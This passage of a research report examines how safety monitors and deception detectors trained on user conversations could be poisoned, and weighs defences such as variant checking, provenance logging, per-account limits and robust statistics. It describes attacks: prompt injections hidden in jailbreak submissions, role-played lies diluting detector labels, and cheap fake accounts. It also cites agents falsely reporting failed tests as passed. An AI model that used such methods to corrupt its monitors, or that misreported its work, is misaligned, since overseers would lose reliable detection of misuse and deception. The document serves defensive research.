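It also makes the attack look less practical. A 5% poisoning rate takes 90 poisoned submissions, a tenth of the 900 the company collected. In the experiment, all 90 came from one family of 300 jailbreaks, so 30% of that family was poisoned. A company would have a fair chance of noticing that many.

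### False alarms as denial of service

Even at the lower figures, a monitor that blocked 40% of harmless conversations would be useless. By comparison, the system Cunningham and colleagues tested on live traffic flagged 0.05% of queries. The company would probably notice the blocking within minutes and go back to the previous version. The attacker would still have delayed the update, and the jailbreak that prompted the update would keep working in the meantime.

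A narrow attack could last longer and do more harm to particular people. For example, a business whose software sends every request in JSON could lose all access to the chatbot, while people typing ordinary questions would see no change. Security engineers call it denial of service when an attacker blocks legitimate users from a system.

*Rapid Poison* argues that a company is less likely to notice an attack with a narrower target. For example, suppose that legal questions make up one in 10,000 harmless conversations, and that the monitor normally flags 0.05% of harmless traffic. If an attack made it flag 98% of the legal questions and nothing else changed, its overall false positive rate would rise only to 0.06%. The company would have to test legal questions separately to see the problem.

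The attacks in the paper were not that precise, though. An attack on one subject raised the false alarm rate on the others to 4.7% on average, almost 100 times the rate in that live trial. A company with a false alarm rate as low as the trial's would probably notice such an increase if it affected much of its traffic. Some attacks were much more selective, including those on HTML and YAML, which caused almost no false alarms in other formats.

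False alarms can also lead to missed attacks. After each update, Peng and colleagues adjusted the monitor's threshold so that it refused about as many ordinary queries as before. This is sensible when the training data is clean. But if poisoned data had made the monitor give many harmless conversations high scores, the same adjustment would raise the threshold and let more real attacks through. An automatic rule like this could also hide the false alarms from the company.

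### The defences tested

The researchers tried two defences. In one, a small Gemini model checked each submission for hidden instructions before any variants were written. It missed 10.3% of the poisoned submissions and wrongly flagged 3.8% of the clean ones. It did worse on some kinds of poison, missing 24.1% of the submissions designed to cause false alarms on coding tasks.

The paper does not report how a monitor behaves after training on the submissions that pass this screening. At the average miss rate, about two of the 18 poisoned submissions would pass and produce six to eight records. An attacker would have to send about 175 to get 18 through, and the screening model would catch more than 150 of them, which should alert the company.

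Losing the wrongly flagged submissions should do little harm, because Rapid Response can work from a single example. A company can usually discard anything suspicious, and have a person check the submission when it is the only report of a new attack. Repairing submissions is less promising. When the researchers removed the instructions the screening model had found, 35% of the correctly flagged submissions were left empty and 56% still contained pieces of the injection.

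The other defence was to change the model that writes the variants. Meta SecAlign is a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained to ignore instructions hidden in its input. When it replaced Gemini in the attack on professional law, false alarms on legal questions fell from 98% to 0%.

This striking result comes from one test on one subject. The paper notes that a model that resists injection may also write worse variants. The loss may not be large, since Peng and colleagues got their main results with another 70-billion-parameter Llama model. In their tests, switching from the weakest variant writer to the strongest reduced attack success by about 40%, far less than using variants at all did.

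### How much depends on prompt injection

The obvious objection to *Rapid Poison* is that its strongest results depend on a successful prompt injection. When the researchers attacked product names without one, the monitor flagged only 6% to 9.5% of harmless questions containing the name, instead of 95% or more. That would still annoy many users, but it is close to the side effect Anthropic saw without an attacker. On this view, the paper has found a fault in the model that writes the variants, and better models will fix it.

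The paper replies that its injections were fixed texts written by hand, so its results understate what a determined attacker could do. It cites several studies in which attackers got past defences, including SecAlign itself, by adapting to them. In one, by Nasr and colleagues, adaptive attackers succeeded more than 90% of the time against defences previously reported to have almost no failures.

Those studies are a good reason not to assume the 0% will last. But an attacker who adapts needs to learn which attempts worked, which is harder here than in most tests of prompt injection. The company does not show users the variants or reveal which submissions it used. The attacker would have to wait, perhaps for days, for the next version of the monitor and then work out from its behaviour whether the poison worked. Practising on a copy would help an attacker who knew which model the company used,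 especially if its weights were public. Nobody has tested an adaptive attack on a defended version of Rapid Response, so we don't know how much these obstacles matter.

A company can protect itself without settling this question. It can assume that some injections will succeed and check what the model writes.

### Checking the variants

An attacker who wants to cause false alarms needs harmless text to be stored as harmful. To prevent this, another model could read each variant and discard any that do not ask for anything harmful. *Rapid Poison* lists this as a possible defence but does not test it, and warns that a strict filter could remove unusual variants that the monitor needs in its training data.

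The paper's figures suggest that the loss would be tolerable. The model that checked the submissions failed to recognise 10% of the ordinary jailbreaks as harmful. If it did about as well on variants, the company would lose roughly a tenth of perhaps 1,000 good ones. It would lose more of the jailbreaks written in code or cipher, which can look like nonsense. An attacker might respond by submitting borderline text that the checking model mistakes for harmful, such as questions from security researchers. The false alarms would then affect people whose work already looks suspicious.

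Sangfor, a Chinese security company, already checks the variants it generates. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the system that has updated the company's monitor since April 2026. For each new threat, staff collect at least 30 examples and confirm that the threat is real. Language models then write about 4,000 training records, half harmful and half harmless. Another model checks every label against a description of that threat, and any record that fails is rewritten. The system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats in two months, usually in 16 to 24 hours each.

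This design should make the false alarms in *Rapid Poison* harder to cause. When the threat is a new style of jailbreak, the models take only the style from the reported examples. They apply it to requests from Sangfor's own collection, which already have labels, so an attacker's text supplies neither the content nor the label. Instructions hidden in the reported examples could still affect the models.

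The harmless half of the data also uses the new style or covers the new subject, which teaches the monitor not to flag everything of that kind. In tests without an attacker, the original monitor flagged 66.9% of harmless role-play prompts, and the updated one flagged 1.7%. *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026) describes similar data for a monitor of AI agents, in which each risky example has a harmless counterpart with the same surface features.

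Pairs may not be enough against a large attack. In the experiment on general traffic, both the 3,000 harmless training prompts and the poisoned text came from WildChat. The monitor still flagged 39% to 50% of harmless prompts, even though it was trained on many correctly labelled examples of the same kind.

Sangfor's system could also make some poison more effective. After checking the labels, it keeps every record that the current monitor gets wrong or is unsure about, but only some of those it gets right. A harmless record wrongly labelled harmful looks like a mistake by the monitor, so the system would keep it. If 40 such records passed the label check in a batch of 4,000, their share would rise from 1% to between 1.4% and 2%, because the system typically keeps only 50% to 70% of each batch.

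Each round starts from the base model, and Sangfor can undo a bad update by returning to the previous version. But the system keeps the data from all earlier rounds, so unnoticed poison would carry over into every later version. Ming and colleagues write that human confirmation of each threat keeps the process "hard to poison", but they did not test this. Staff confirm the original examples, while the attack in *Rapid Poison* works through the records that the models write afterwards.

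## Could deception detectors be poisoned through user conversations?

An analyst can usually confirm a reported jailbreak by trying it on a model. Lies are harder to confirm, because the same sentence can be a lie from one speaker and an honest statement from another.

To deceive someone is to lead them to believe something the speaker thinks is false. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, focus on the narrower category of strategic deception, in which an AI system systematically tries to cause a false belief to bring about some outcome. Under either definition, a label of deception, unlike a label of factual error, depends on what the model believed, which the transcript may not reveal. Smith and colleagues count a model as believing something to the extent that assuming it does helps predict its behaviour.

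Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) show in *Telling FIBS* that the text of a statement may not reveal whether it is a lie. They asked two models whether they had a particular hidden goal, and both denied it. Only one had learned that goal in training, so its denial was a lie and the other model's was true. A probe on the models' activations separated the two sets of denials with an AUROC of 99.5%, but the researchers could label the denials only because they knew how each model had been trained.

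Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) present evidence in *Did you lie?* that models trained to lie may not hold the beliefs they are meant to contradict, so their false statements may not be lies. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues probably found such a case in a model trained to do badly at maths on purpose and to deny it. Their probe reached only 63% on the denials, and their follow-up tests suggest that the model may not have believed it had this goal when asked. The probe reached 93% when the conversation included an example of the behaviour.

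### Three kinds of false statement

Suppose a user is writing a detective story and asks a chatbot to play a murderer with a false alibi. The chatbot says it was at home all evening. Nobody is misled, so the right label is "not deceptive". The right label would be different if a company had told the chatbot to play a role with customers who believed what it said.

If a chatbot names the wrong winner of an election held after its training data ends, it has made an honest mistake. A hallucination detector should flag the mistake, but a deception detector should not.

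Finally, a coding agent runs some tests, detects that they failed, and tells the user that they passed. The agent represents the statement as false and the user will rely on it, so the label should be "deceptive". If the agent had misread the results, the false statement would be another honest mistake.

| Case | Does the model represent the statement as false? | Will the user take it as true? | Label |
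|---|---|---|---|
| Playing a liar at the user's request | Usually | No | Not deceptive |
| Honest mistake | No | Yes | Not deceptive |
| Hiding a failed test | Yes | Yes | Deceptive |

In real transcripts, it is often unclear whether a model is lying or playing a role. MASK, a widely used honesty benchmark, includes a prompt that casts the model as a secret service agent who must reassure the President after a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the false reassurance, but surrounded it with stage directions about its posture and steady voice. MASK would count the answer as dishonest, but Smith and colleagues doubt that the model believed the scene was real.

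A prompt can also change what a model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, they found it very hard to get Gemini to drop the claim. They concluded that the prompt had probably changed Gemini's belief about its own identity, in which case the false answer was honest.

### How users produce role-played lies

*AI Fiction in the Wild* (Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh, 2026) examined more than 500,000 English conversations in WildChat and found that over a third involved stories, role-play or other fiction. A small number of heavy users accounted for much of it, and one of them reworked the same story in more than 30 similar conversations. Most fiction contains no lies told in character, but an attacker who requested many scenes with such lies would not stand out by volume or repetition alone.

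Games can produce role-played lies even faster. In *RogueAI* (Candussio, Ballarin and colleagues, 2026), a player questions two chatbots about a fictional incident, knowing that one of them is allowed to lie. The public completed 415 sessions in Italian over three days. The researchers suggest using the game to collect data, but the deceptive chatbot doesn't have to lie, so labelling all its answers "deceptive" would mislabel the true ones. It also tended to give shorter, more hedged and less helpful answers. A simple rule based on such cues identified it 75.6% of the time, compared with 56.6% for players. A detector trained on these sessions might learn to recognise unhelpful answers instead of lies.

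### Where detectors get their examples

Researchers have mostly obtained examples of deception by telling models to lie. In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained a linear probe on simple facts that a model repeated after being told to pretend to be either honest or deceptive. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) reports that this probe reached an AUROC above 96% on tests that included concealed insider trading and deliberate underperformance.

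Natarajan and colleagues applied the method to a smaller model, Gemma 2 9B, with about 200 facts in each training set. The model's words were the same under both instructions, and the researchers cut off the end of each statement so the probe could not learn from whether the statement was true. They tested the probes on ten datasets, some of them from Liars' Bench, a benchmark of honest and deceptive answers. The original instructions gave an average AUROC of 68.9%. A better pair of instructions raised it to 72.1%, and picking the best pair for each dataset after seeing the results gave 79.7%.

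Across 2,000 probes, the choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, while the choice of facts explained only 2.5%. The most important part of the training data for this kind of detector is therefore a few sentences that the developer writes without user input.

Later training sets are much larger but still mostly scripted. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) used DolusChat, which has 65,000 examples. Each example gives the model some facts, one of them sensitive, and pairs a truthful answer to a question with a deceptive one.

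The FIBS dataset, which Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues released in October 2026, has 163,016 transcripts. About 76% are conversations from existing datasets with two added turns: a follow-up question, such as whether the previous answer was accurate, and an honest or false reply. Another 18% come from models that the researchers instructed or pressured to lie, or had play games in which some players have to lie. The rest cover special cases, such as an assistant misreporting what a software tool returned.

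The FIBS team avoid judging intent by labelling "knowing falsehoods", meaning statements that the model believes to be false. They also chose examples where the truth is clear from the conversation or from common knowledge. This makes labelling far easier, but many lies told in a game or an assigned role also count as positive examples. Some of those should be labelled "not deceptive" under the definition above.

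None of these detectors was trained on a company's stored conversations with its users, and there appears to be no public account of one that was. The nearest documented practice is at OpenAI, where Williams, Sheahan and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations for *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. The conversations came from users who allow the company to use their data to improve its models. A GPT-5 model labelled replies for several kinds of misbehaviour close to deception. Per 100,000 GPT-5.4 replies, it found about 207 cases of lying about tools, 259 of misrepresenting whether work was complete, and 322 of presenting claims as true when GPT-5.4's reasoning indicated otherwise.

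OpenAI used these labels to measure how often models misbehave, and the paper does not describe training a detector on them. The risk from users therefore depends on a company training a detector on such labels, which none is known to have done. That would be a small step, though, since the conversations and labels already exist.

### How correct labels could do harm

A company might train a deception detector on user conversations to reduce false alarms. Natarajan and colleagues note that probes trained on lies a model was instructed to tell often flag harmless fiction and role-play. An obvious fix is to add fiction from real user conversations to the training data, labelled "not deceptive".

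That label is correct, but training on it could still make the detector worse at catching real lies. The model may represent its statement as false both when it role-plays a lie and when it actually lies. If the detector cannot tell the two apart in the activations, each harmless example lowers the score it gives to real lies. Attacks on misuse detectors generally need harmful text labelled "harmless", whereas here an attacker could succeed with accurately labelled records.

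Suppose a developer trains on 100,000 replies, of which 207 contain real lies about tools. An attacker adds 207 role-played lies of the same kind, about 0.2% of the training set. If a detector could not separate the two groups, its most accurate estimate would be a 50% probability of deception for every such reply. With 1,000 role-played lies instead, that probability would be 17%.

The result depends heavily on how the developer selects the harmless examples. If the developer kept all 207 real lies and drew an equal number of other replies at random, fewer than one of the attacker's 207 records would enter the training set on average. But a developer trying to reduce false alarms might naturally prefer harmless replies that the current detector had wrongly flagged, and then most of the attacker's records could enter.

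The damage may be smaller than this for two reasons. Ordinary users' fiction would have the same effect, so a developer would probably notice the problem before any attacker exploited it. The finding that different kinds of deception need different probes also suggests that models do not represent all lies alike. A detector might therefore learn to separate a fictional murderer's alibi from a false test report, though it would have more trouble with role-play that closely resembles the work the developer wants to monitor. Nobody appears to have tested this on a deception detector.

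Labelling the role-play "deceptive" would cause the opposite problem, since the detector would learn to flag more fiction. The developer might then raise the threshold, which can make the detector miss much more deception. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested a probe for falsified reports on records from Gemini agents and measured an AUROC of 97.9%. The probe caught 56.8% of the records with falsification at a threshold that flagged 2% of neutral turns, but only 18.9% at a threshold that flagged 1%.

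### When a language model assigns the labels

Few people could read 1.3 million conversations, so a company that trained on its logs would almost certainly have a language model label them. This would give users another way to affect the labels, because the labelling model reads what they wrote.

This problem is especially hard to solve for deception. When a model labels factual errors, a developer can tell it to ignore the user's claims and check a reliable source. But whether a false statement was deceptive can depend on what the user knew and asked for, so the labelling model has to consider the user's account. If a user describes a conversation as a game, that may be true, or it may be an attempt to get a real lie labelled harmless. A user who accuses an honest model of lying could also get its honest statements labelled deceptive.

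No published experiment appears to have measured how much users can influence a model that labels deception, but related experiments give reason for concern. Boisvert and colleagues' poisoned web records had passed checks by two language models. In *Rapid Poison*, models that were supposed only to rewrite jailbreaks followed instructions hidden in the jailbreaks.

A labelling model can also be poisoned. *BadJudge* (2025) studied language models that score other models' answers. Poisoning 1% of such a judge's training data with a backdoor tripled the score of the attacker's model. With 10% poisoned, a judge of toxic content passed toxic prompts 89% of the time. These attacks require access to the judge's training data, so a user could attempt them only if the company also trained the judge on user conversations. In that case, one set of poisoned conversations could corrupt both the judge and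 the detector trained on its labels.

Labelling models have blind spots even when nobody attacks them. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues tested Chinese models that make false statements on politically sensitive subjects. They took their labels from Claude Haiku 4.5 because they expected that a judge with the same censorship would not flag these statements.

Labels can also get worse when the judge cannot read the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, used a GPT-5 judge to estimate how often OpenAI's models misbehave. Hiding the reasoning from the judge increased the average error only slightly, from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0. But the error roughly tripled for concealed uncertainty, perhaps because a model can present a guess as certain without leaving any sign of it in the answer.

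The FIBS team kept statements from their games only when two passes by a judge agreed. Like Reflection AI's rule for disputed passages, this does little to catch mistakes that the labelling model makes consistently. Based on labels from Claude Fable 5, the FIBS team estimate that 0.74% of their labels are wrong, or about 1,200 transcripts. This estimate leaves out any mistakes that Claude Fable 5 shares with the original labels. In some backdoor experiments, 250 poisoned records were enough, but scattered errors do far less harm than errors that share a feature, so the dataset can still be sound.

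### Scripted data and what it costs

The simplest defense is to keep training detectors on scripted data, which chatbot users cannot add to. Outsiders can still influence scripted data, since several parts of FIBS build on datasets that other people uploaded to a public website. But those files are fixed, so a developer can inspect them once, whereas logs of user conversations keep growing.

The results so far favour this approach. The best probe trained on FIBS reached an AUROC of 98.7% on SHADE-Arena, where agents pursue a hidden task alongside their assigned one. The best text-reading monitor that saw the same actions but not the agent's reasoning reached 97.7%. A detector trained on scripted lies can therefore learn a good deal about realistic sabotage.

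The drawback of scripted data is that it differs from the data a detector will be used on. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues call their dataset "largely artificial", and only 5.5% of its transcripts contain any reasoning. Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues found that false alarms could rise to impractical levels when a detector's training data did not match the data it was used on. In the tests by Natarajan and colleagues, probes trained on part of the dataset they were tested on reached at least 99.3% on nine of the ten datasets, far above the standard probe's 68.9% average. Some of that gap may come from quirks of each dataset, but it still gives developers a reason to want examples from real use.

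Models can often distinguish tests from real use. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts, it labeled at least 98.9% of those from each group of standard tests as tests, but labeled only 5.4% of real conversations that way. A detector trained entirely on scripts could learn features that are absent when a model deceives a real user.

More scripted data may narrow the gap, since the FIBS probes were still improving when the researchers ran out of training examples. If a company does want real examples, the safest are probably those it can label from its own records. For example, if an agent reports that a test passed but the company's log shows that the agent received a failure message, the company doesn't have to rely on the user's account of the conversation. The user may still have asked for a pretend report, so a person would need to check the request. Such examples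 would not cover lies about a model's goals or its confidence, because the company would have no record to check them against.

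## Can tracing where records come from keep poison out?

A company can keep chatbot users' conversations out of a monitor's training set by using only scripted data. If it wants real conversations, it can instead check their provenance, meaning the account, channel, time and processing steps recorded for each one. An attacker can make a poisoned conversation read like an ordinary one, but still has to send it from some account at some time. A provenance filter uses this information to decide which conversations to accept.

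### How a provenance filter works

The company starts by logging where each conversation came from when it arrives. *AI Data Security* (2025) recommends keeping such logs in a signed, append-only database, in which staff can add entries but cannot secretly change old ones. If the database fails its signature check before a training run, the company should stop the run and audit the data. The US National Security Agency wrote this guidance with the FBI, the US cybersecurity agency CISA, and partner agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the UK. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), voluntary guidance from the US standards agency NIST, catalogues attacks on AI systems, including poisoning, and the countermeasures.

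A signed database guards against an employee or intruder who edits records later. It does little against a user who submits a poisoned conversation, because that conversation also gets a valid signature.

One entry per conversation is also too coarse, because an agent's record mixes the user's words with the model's and with text from web pages. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) describes the same weakness in data collected from the web, where developers mostly judge whole documents and do not separate a page's own text from the comments strangers add. If a monitor's developer logs the origin of each passage, staff can later find every record that contains text from a particular web page.

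Next, the company removes near-duplicates, so that 100 lightly edited copies of a conversation count as one. This stops only careless attackers, since a language model can easily write 100 different versions. The copies are still worth recording before they are deleted, because they suggest that the accounts that sent them are linked.

The company then limits how many records it takes from each account and from each group of accounts that seem to have the same owner. For spam filters, Bursztein (2018), in *Attacks against machine learning*, recommends either such a limit or giving less weight to each further example from the same user. The limit on training records can be very low because, unlike a limit on chatbot use, it doesn't inconvenience honest users.

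Finally, the company holds new records back for some weeks and discards those from accounts that it bans in the meantime. An attacker can insert false text into a site such as Wikipedia just before a scheduled snapshot, so the NSA guidance similarly advises such sites to freeze edits for long enough to review them before releasing the snapshot. A delay does not help if nobody investigates, and an account that sends two odd conversations and then goes quiet may never attract attention. The delay also slows the response to new jailbreaks, which Anthropic aims to complete within days to weeks. To avoid that, a company could use records straight away if a person has checked them and hold back only the rest.

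### Withdrawing a bad source

When a company discovers a malicious account, it has to remove the account's conversations and any training examples generated from them. *Rapid Poison* warns that one submission can expand into hundreds of training examples, so each generated example needs to carry the identifier of its source conversation. The NSA guidance recommends storing every lasting change to a piece of data as a new, documented entry, which would provide that link. Staff could then delete a bad conversation together with everything generated from it. They would also have to retrain the monitor from a version that predates the poison, because deleting data does not undo what the monitor has already learned from it.

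Labels can also descend from poisoned records. In self-training, a poisoned detector labels other people's conversations, so the company has to know which version of the detector assigned each label and redo the affected ones. In HaloScope, the hallucination detector that learns from unlabelled answers, every record helps set the directions that determine all the labels, so withdrawing one source means recomputing every label.

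### What a limit per account costs an attacker

In experiments on users' ratings, Hilel and colleagues found that 100 poisoned records were enough to have a statistically significant effect on a chat model. Even when mixed with 10,000 ordinary records, the poison led the model to choose false financial news 73% of the time, up from 34% before the attack. Suppose, then, that an attacker wants to get 100 poisoned records into a monitor's training set.

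*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) works out the cost of a similar attack, in which fake users vote on Chatbot Arena, a public site that ranks chatbots. Without the part that applies only to voting, its formula is

$$C=\left\lceil \frac{N}{m}\right\rceil c_{\text{account}}+N\,c_{\text{action}}$$

Here *N* is the number of poisoned records, *m* is the limit on records per account, and the two *c* terms are the prices of an account and of sending one record. The brackets mean rounding up. With a limit of two, sending 100 poisoned records takes 50 accounts.

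Fake accounts are cheap. Many platforms require new users to enter a code sent to a phone number, and vendors sell these verifications in bulk. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (2025) gives their average prices on social media and commercial platforms for the year to July 2025.

| Country of the phone number | Price per verification | 50 accounts | 10,000 accounts |
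|---|---|---|---|
| UK | $0.10 | $5 | $1,000 |
| US | $0.26 | $13 | $2,600 |
| Australia | $3.24 | $162 | $32,400 |
| Japan | $4.93 | $247 | $49,300 |

The real cost would be higher, because some verifications fail and the attacker also has to disguise where the accounts connect from. When the Cambridge researchers tried to verify fake US Facebook accounts, one large vendor's service worked 21% of the time and another's more than 90%. Much of the difference came from whether the vendor used physical SIM cards or virtual numbers, which many platforms now block. Even at 21%, an attacker who paid for every failure would spend only about $62 to verify 50 US accounts.

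The company should apply the limit before it selects records for training, as the last column of the table shows. Suppose it trains on one conversation in 200, chosen at random. If it applies the limit of two conversations per account after that choice, 50 accounts that send 1,000 conversations each will place about 98 poisoned records. If it applies the limit first, the attacker needs about 10,000 accounts to place that many. This advantage shrinks if the company prefers unusual or suspicious conversations, because the attacker can write conversations to match.

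Accepting records only from trusted accounts would raise the price further, but people sell those too. DomainTools' *SecuritySnack* found shops openly offering Google advertising accounts with elevated trust, for up to €300, and TikTok accounts that have passed China's real-name check. Attackers can also hijack accounts with a long honest history, as spammers did to mark their own messages as "not spam". Bursztein notes that limits on each account help create the black market in accounts. Still, an attacker running 50 accounts could make a mistake with any of them that connects them.

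### Can a company tell which accounts belong together?

AI companies do catch large networks of fake accounts. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses three Chinese AI laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude for training their own models. Anthropic connected the accounts to the laboratories through IP addresses, request metadata and other technical traces. In one campaign, accounts also shared payment methods and sent requests in coordinated patterns.

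The case also shows how many accounts a well-funded group can run. One network that resold access ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, and new accounts replaced those that Anthropic banned. At two records each, they could supply 40,000 poisoned records. The comparison is only about scale, because the network used Anthropic's API and cloud platforms, and the company's consumer terms do not allow training on that traffic.

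A poisoning campaign would probably be harder to detect than this kind of copying. The 24,000 accounts averaged more than 600 exchanges each, and Anthropic describes a huge volume of repetitive requests aimed at a few abilities as a hallmark of such copying. Fifty accounts that each send two poisoned conversations among normal ones would not show that pattern.

### A direct test against poisoning

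In *Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning Models* (2017), Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues tested a provenance filter, though on small classifiers and simulated devices. Their method groups untrusted records by source, such as a device or an account. It trains the classifier with and without each source, then compares the results on data known to be clean. If the classifier does better without a source, the filter discards everything from it. The method tests whole sources because one poisoned record rarely changes accuracy enough to notice, while all the records from a bad source together may.

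In one experiment, poisoning 200 of 1,000 training points cut accuracy by about 20% when there was no defence. The filter needed at least 120 clean points for comparison before it helped. With 280, it restored almost all the lost accuracy. In another experiment, it stopped helping once half the devices were compromised. It could also slightly reduce accuracy when the attack was weak. In one setting with 10% of devices compromised, accuracy was 83.4% with the filter and 85.8% without any defence.

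The attacker in these tests tried to lower overall accuracy, which is what the filter measures. A backdoor leaves ordinary accuracy almost unchanged, so the filter would miss it unless the clean data contained the attacker's feature. Baracaldo and colleagues also treated the sources as independent and left collusion between them for later work.

Collusion between accounts could defeat the method completely. In the simple monitor described earlier, where a rare feature appears only in poisoned records, 100 such records lower the predicted probability of harm from 98% to 6.6%. If they come from 50 accounts, removing one account raises the probability only to 6.8%, a change so small that the filter would keep all 50. Removing the whole group would bring the probability back to 98%, so the company has to link the accounts before it runs the comparison.

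For the other measures, the evidence comes from security practice or from other kinds of abuse.

| Measure | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Discarding sources that lower accuracy | Tested against poisoning by Baracaldo and colleagues, on small simulated classifiers |
| Signed provenance log | Official guidance, no test on a poisoned monitor |
| Removing near-duplicates | Official guidance, mainly to improve data quality |
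| Limit per account | Bursztein's advice for spam filters, and cost estimates for fake votes |
| Linking accounts | Anthropic's use of it against the copying of its models |
| Delayed use | Official guidance for snapshots of public websites |
| Withdrawing descendants | Follows from how training works, no published test on a monitor |

### Shutting out new users also shuts out misuse

A stricter company might accept records only from accounts that are old, paid for or tied to a verified identity. This would exclude much of what a misuse detector has to learn. Companies ban people they catch, and those who return use new accounts, so new accounts probably produce far more than their share of misuse. If 700 of 1,000 harmful conversations in a log came from accounts less than a month old, excluding those accounts would remove 70% of the detector's harmful examples, possibly including the newest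 attack methods.

The company could lose less data by treating the two labels differently. Poison that makes a monitor overlook misuse usually carries the label "harmless", so the company could take "harmless" examples only from established accounts and accept "harmful" examples from any account once a human reviewer has confirmed the label. That review would also stop attackers from causing false alarms by getting harmless text labelled "harmful".

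This arrangement could cause false alarms. If most harmful examples come from new accounts and all the harmless ones come from old accounts, the monitor may learn to recognise how new users write and flag them even when they do nothing wrong. To prevent this, the company would also need some harmless conversations from new users, which people would have to check by hand. Nobody appears to have tested this arrangement on a monitor, with or without those conversations.

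### Privacy rules limit tracing

Tracing requires knowing who sent a record, but good privacy practice removes that information. The NSA guidance recommends both tracking where data comes from and masking personal details. A company can partly reconcile the two by replacing each account name with a random code. Developers could then count the records under each code, and only the abuse team could look up the account. Linking accounts is harder to reconcile with privacy because it relies on IP addresses, payment details and similar data.

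Anthropic keeps chats for only 30 days if a user does not allow training on them, but an attacker has to allow it to poison anything, so investigators would normally have up to five years to trace the chats. People who plan to misuse a chatbot have good reason to refuse, so the chats available for training may contain a smaller share of real misuse than the traffic as a whole, while every would-be poisoner opts in.

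An attacker could also delete poisoned chats after a monitor had learned from them. If a company erased the provenance entries along with the text, it could no longer find the variants made from those chats. Keeping only the random code and the list of variants would let the company remove the variants without keeping the conversation.

### Attackers adapt to fixed rules

Attackers who know a rule can stay just within it. With a limit of two records per account, they can send two from each, and with a 60-day delay, they can behave well for 60 days. The leaderboard study tested a check for users whose votes departed from the usual pattern. The check caught attackers who voted at random when the model they wanted to promote was absent, but attackers who copied the public ranking in those cases easily avoided it.

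The NSA guidance suggests that slow changes in a system's performance are more likely to be drift and abrupt ones more likely to be an attack, which would help a patient attacker. Rubinstein and colleagues had shown years earlier that an attacker can poison a network monitor by raising traffic a little each week. The guidance also recommends adding clean data to outnumber a small amount of poison, but this may fail against a backdoor that relies on a feature absent from the clean data.

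Kim, Choo and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation*, propose random audits instead of fixed filters. They model the problem as a game in which the defender first commits to an inspection plan and the attacker then responds. The attacker may learn how often inspections happen, but not which records the inspectors will choose. Security agencies have used the same kind of model to plan patrols at Los Angeles International Airport. Kim and colleagues have not tested this approach on training data.

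Random audits work well when combined with a limit on how many records each account can contribute. Suppose that staff read everything from a random 5% of the accounts that contribute training data. An attacker who sends 100 records from one account has a 5% chance of being inspected. If the limit forces the attacker to spread those records across 50 accounts, the chance that staff inspect at least one is 92%. If staff recognise the poison in only half of the attacker's accounts they inspect, the chance that they catch at least one falls to 72%. They would still have to find the attacker's other accounts, and poison that looks innocent to a human reader would pass.

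### Learning from logs without training on them

A company can avoid most of these problems by training only on synthetic or commissioned conversations, though a dishonest contractor could still poison those. These conversations also match real use less closely, and paying people to write them may not close the gap. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* cites earlier work in which paid online workers rated texts very differently from school teachers. This suggests that hired participants can behave differently from the people they stand in for.

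A compromise is to use the logs to find new attacks and have staff write the training examples. An analyst reads a jailbreak that worked, describes the method, and writes new examples from the description. The attacker's text never enters the training set, so a feature hidden in its wording should not enter either. A close paraphrase would be less safe because it could carry that feature over. Sangfor's system already automates part of this by taking only the style of a reported jailbreak and applying it to requests from its own collection.

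Writing examples by hand is slow, but staff can write 20 and have a language model expand them into 1,000 variants, much as in Rapid Response. That model would read only text from the company's own staff, so an outsider could not hide instructions in its input as the attackers in *Rapid Poison* did. An outsider could still influence which attacks the analysts notice, for example by flooding them with reports of an unimportant one. And the analysts can write only about attacks that someone has found, so they still need a way to search the conversations that the monitor judged harmless.

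## Can robust statistics limit the damage of poison that gets in?

A company that trains on users' conversations will probably let in some poison, however carefully it traces those conversations. Robust statistics starts from the assumption that an unknown part of the data is bad, and its methods are designed to keep that part from moving the result far.

### The mean and the median

The usual description of the problem is Huber's contamination model, which the statistician Peter Huber published in 1964. Each record comes from an honest distribution *X* with probability 1 − ε, and from a distribution *N* that the attacker chooses with probability ε:

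$$P=(1-\varepsilon)X+\varepsilon N$$

*Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2019) also describes a stronger attacker, who sees the honest records first and can replace some of them. A chatbot user can only add records, so Huber's model is closer to the case here.

Suppose 5% of a dataset is poisoned points with a value of 100, and the rest is honest data from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The poison moves the mean from 0 to 5. It moves the median only to about 0.07, the value that has 0.5/0.95 = 52.6% of the honest data, and so half of all the data, below it. If the attacker raises the poisoned values to 1,000, the mean rises to 50 and the median doesn't change.

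Collecting more data does not remove that last small error unless it also lowers the attacker's share of the data. Two distributions of honest data with slightly different means can look identical once an attacker has added suitable poison to each, so no method can tell which one is real. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) calls Huber's model "quite pessimistic" for this reason.

### Why many dimensions make it harder

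Monitors learn from long lists of numbers, such as the 4,096 activations at one layer of Llama 3.1 8B for one token. Suppose honest points vary independently in each of these 4,096 dimensions, again with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A typical honest point then lies about √4,096 = 64 from the centre.

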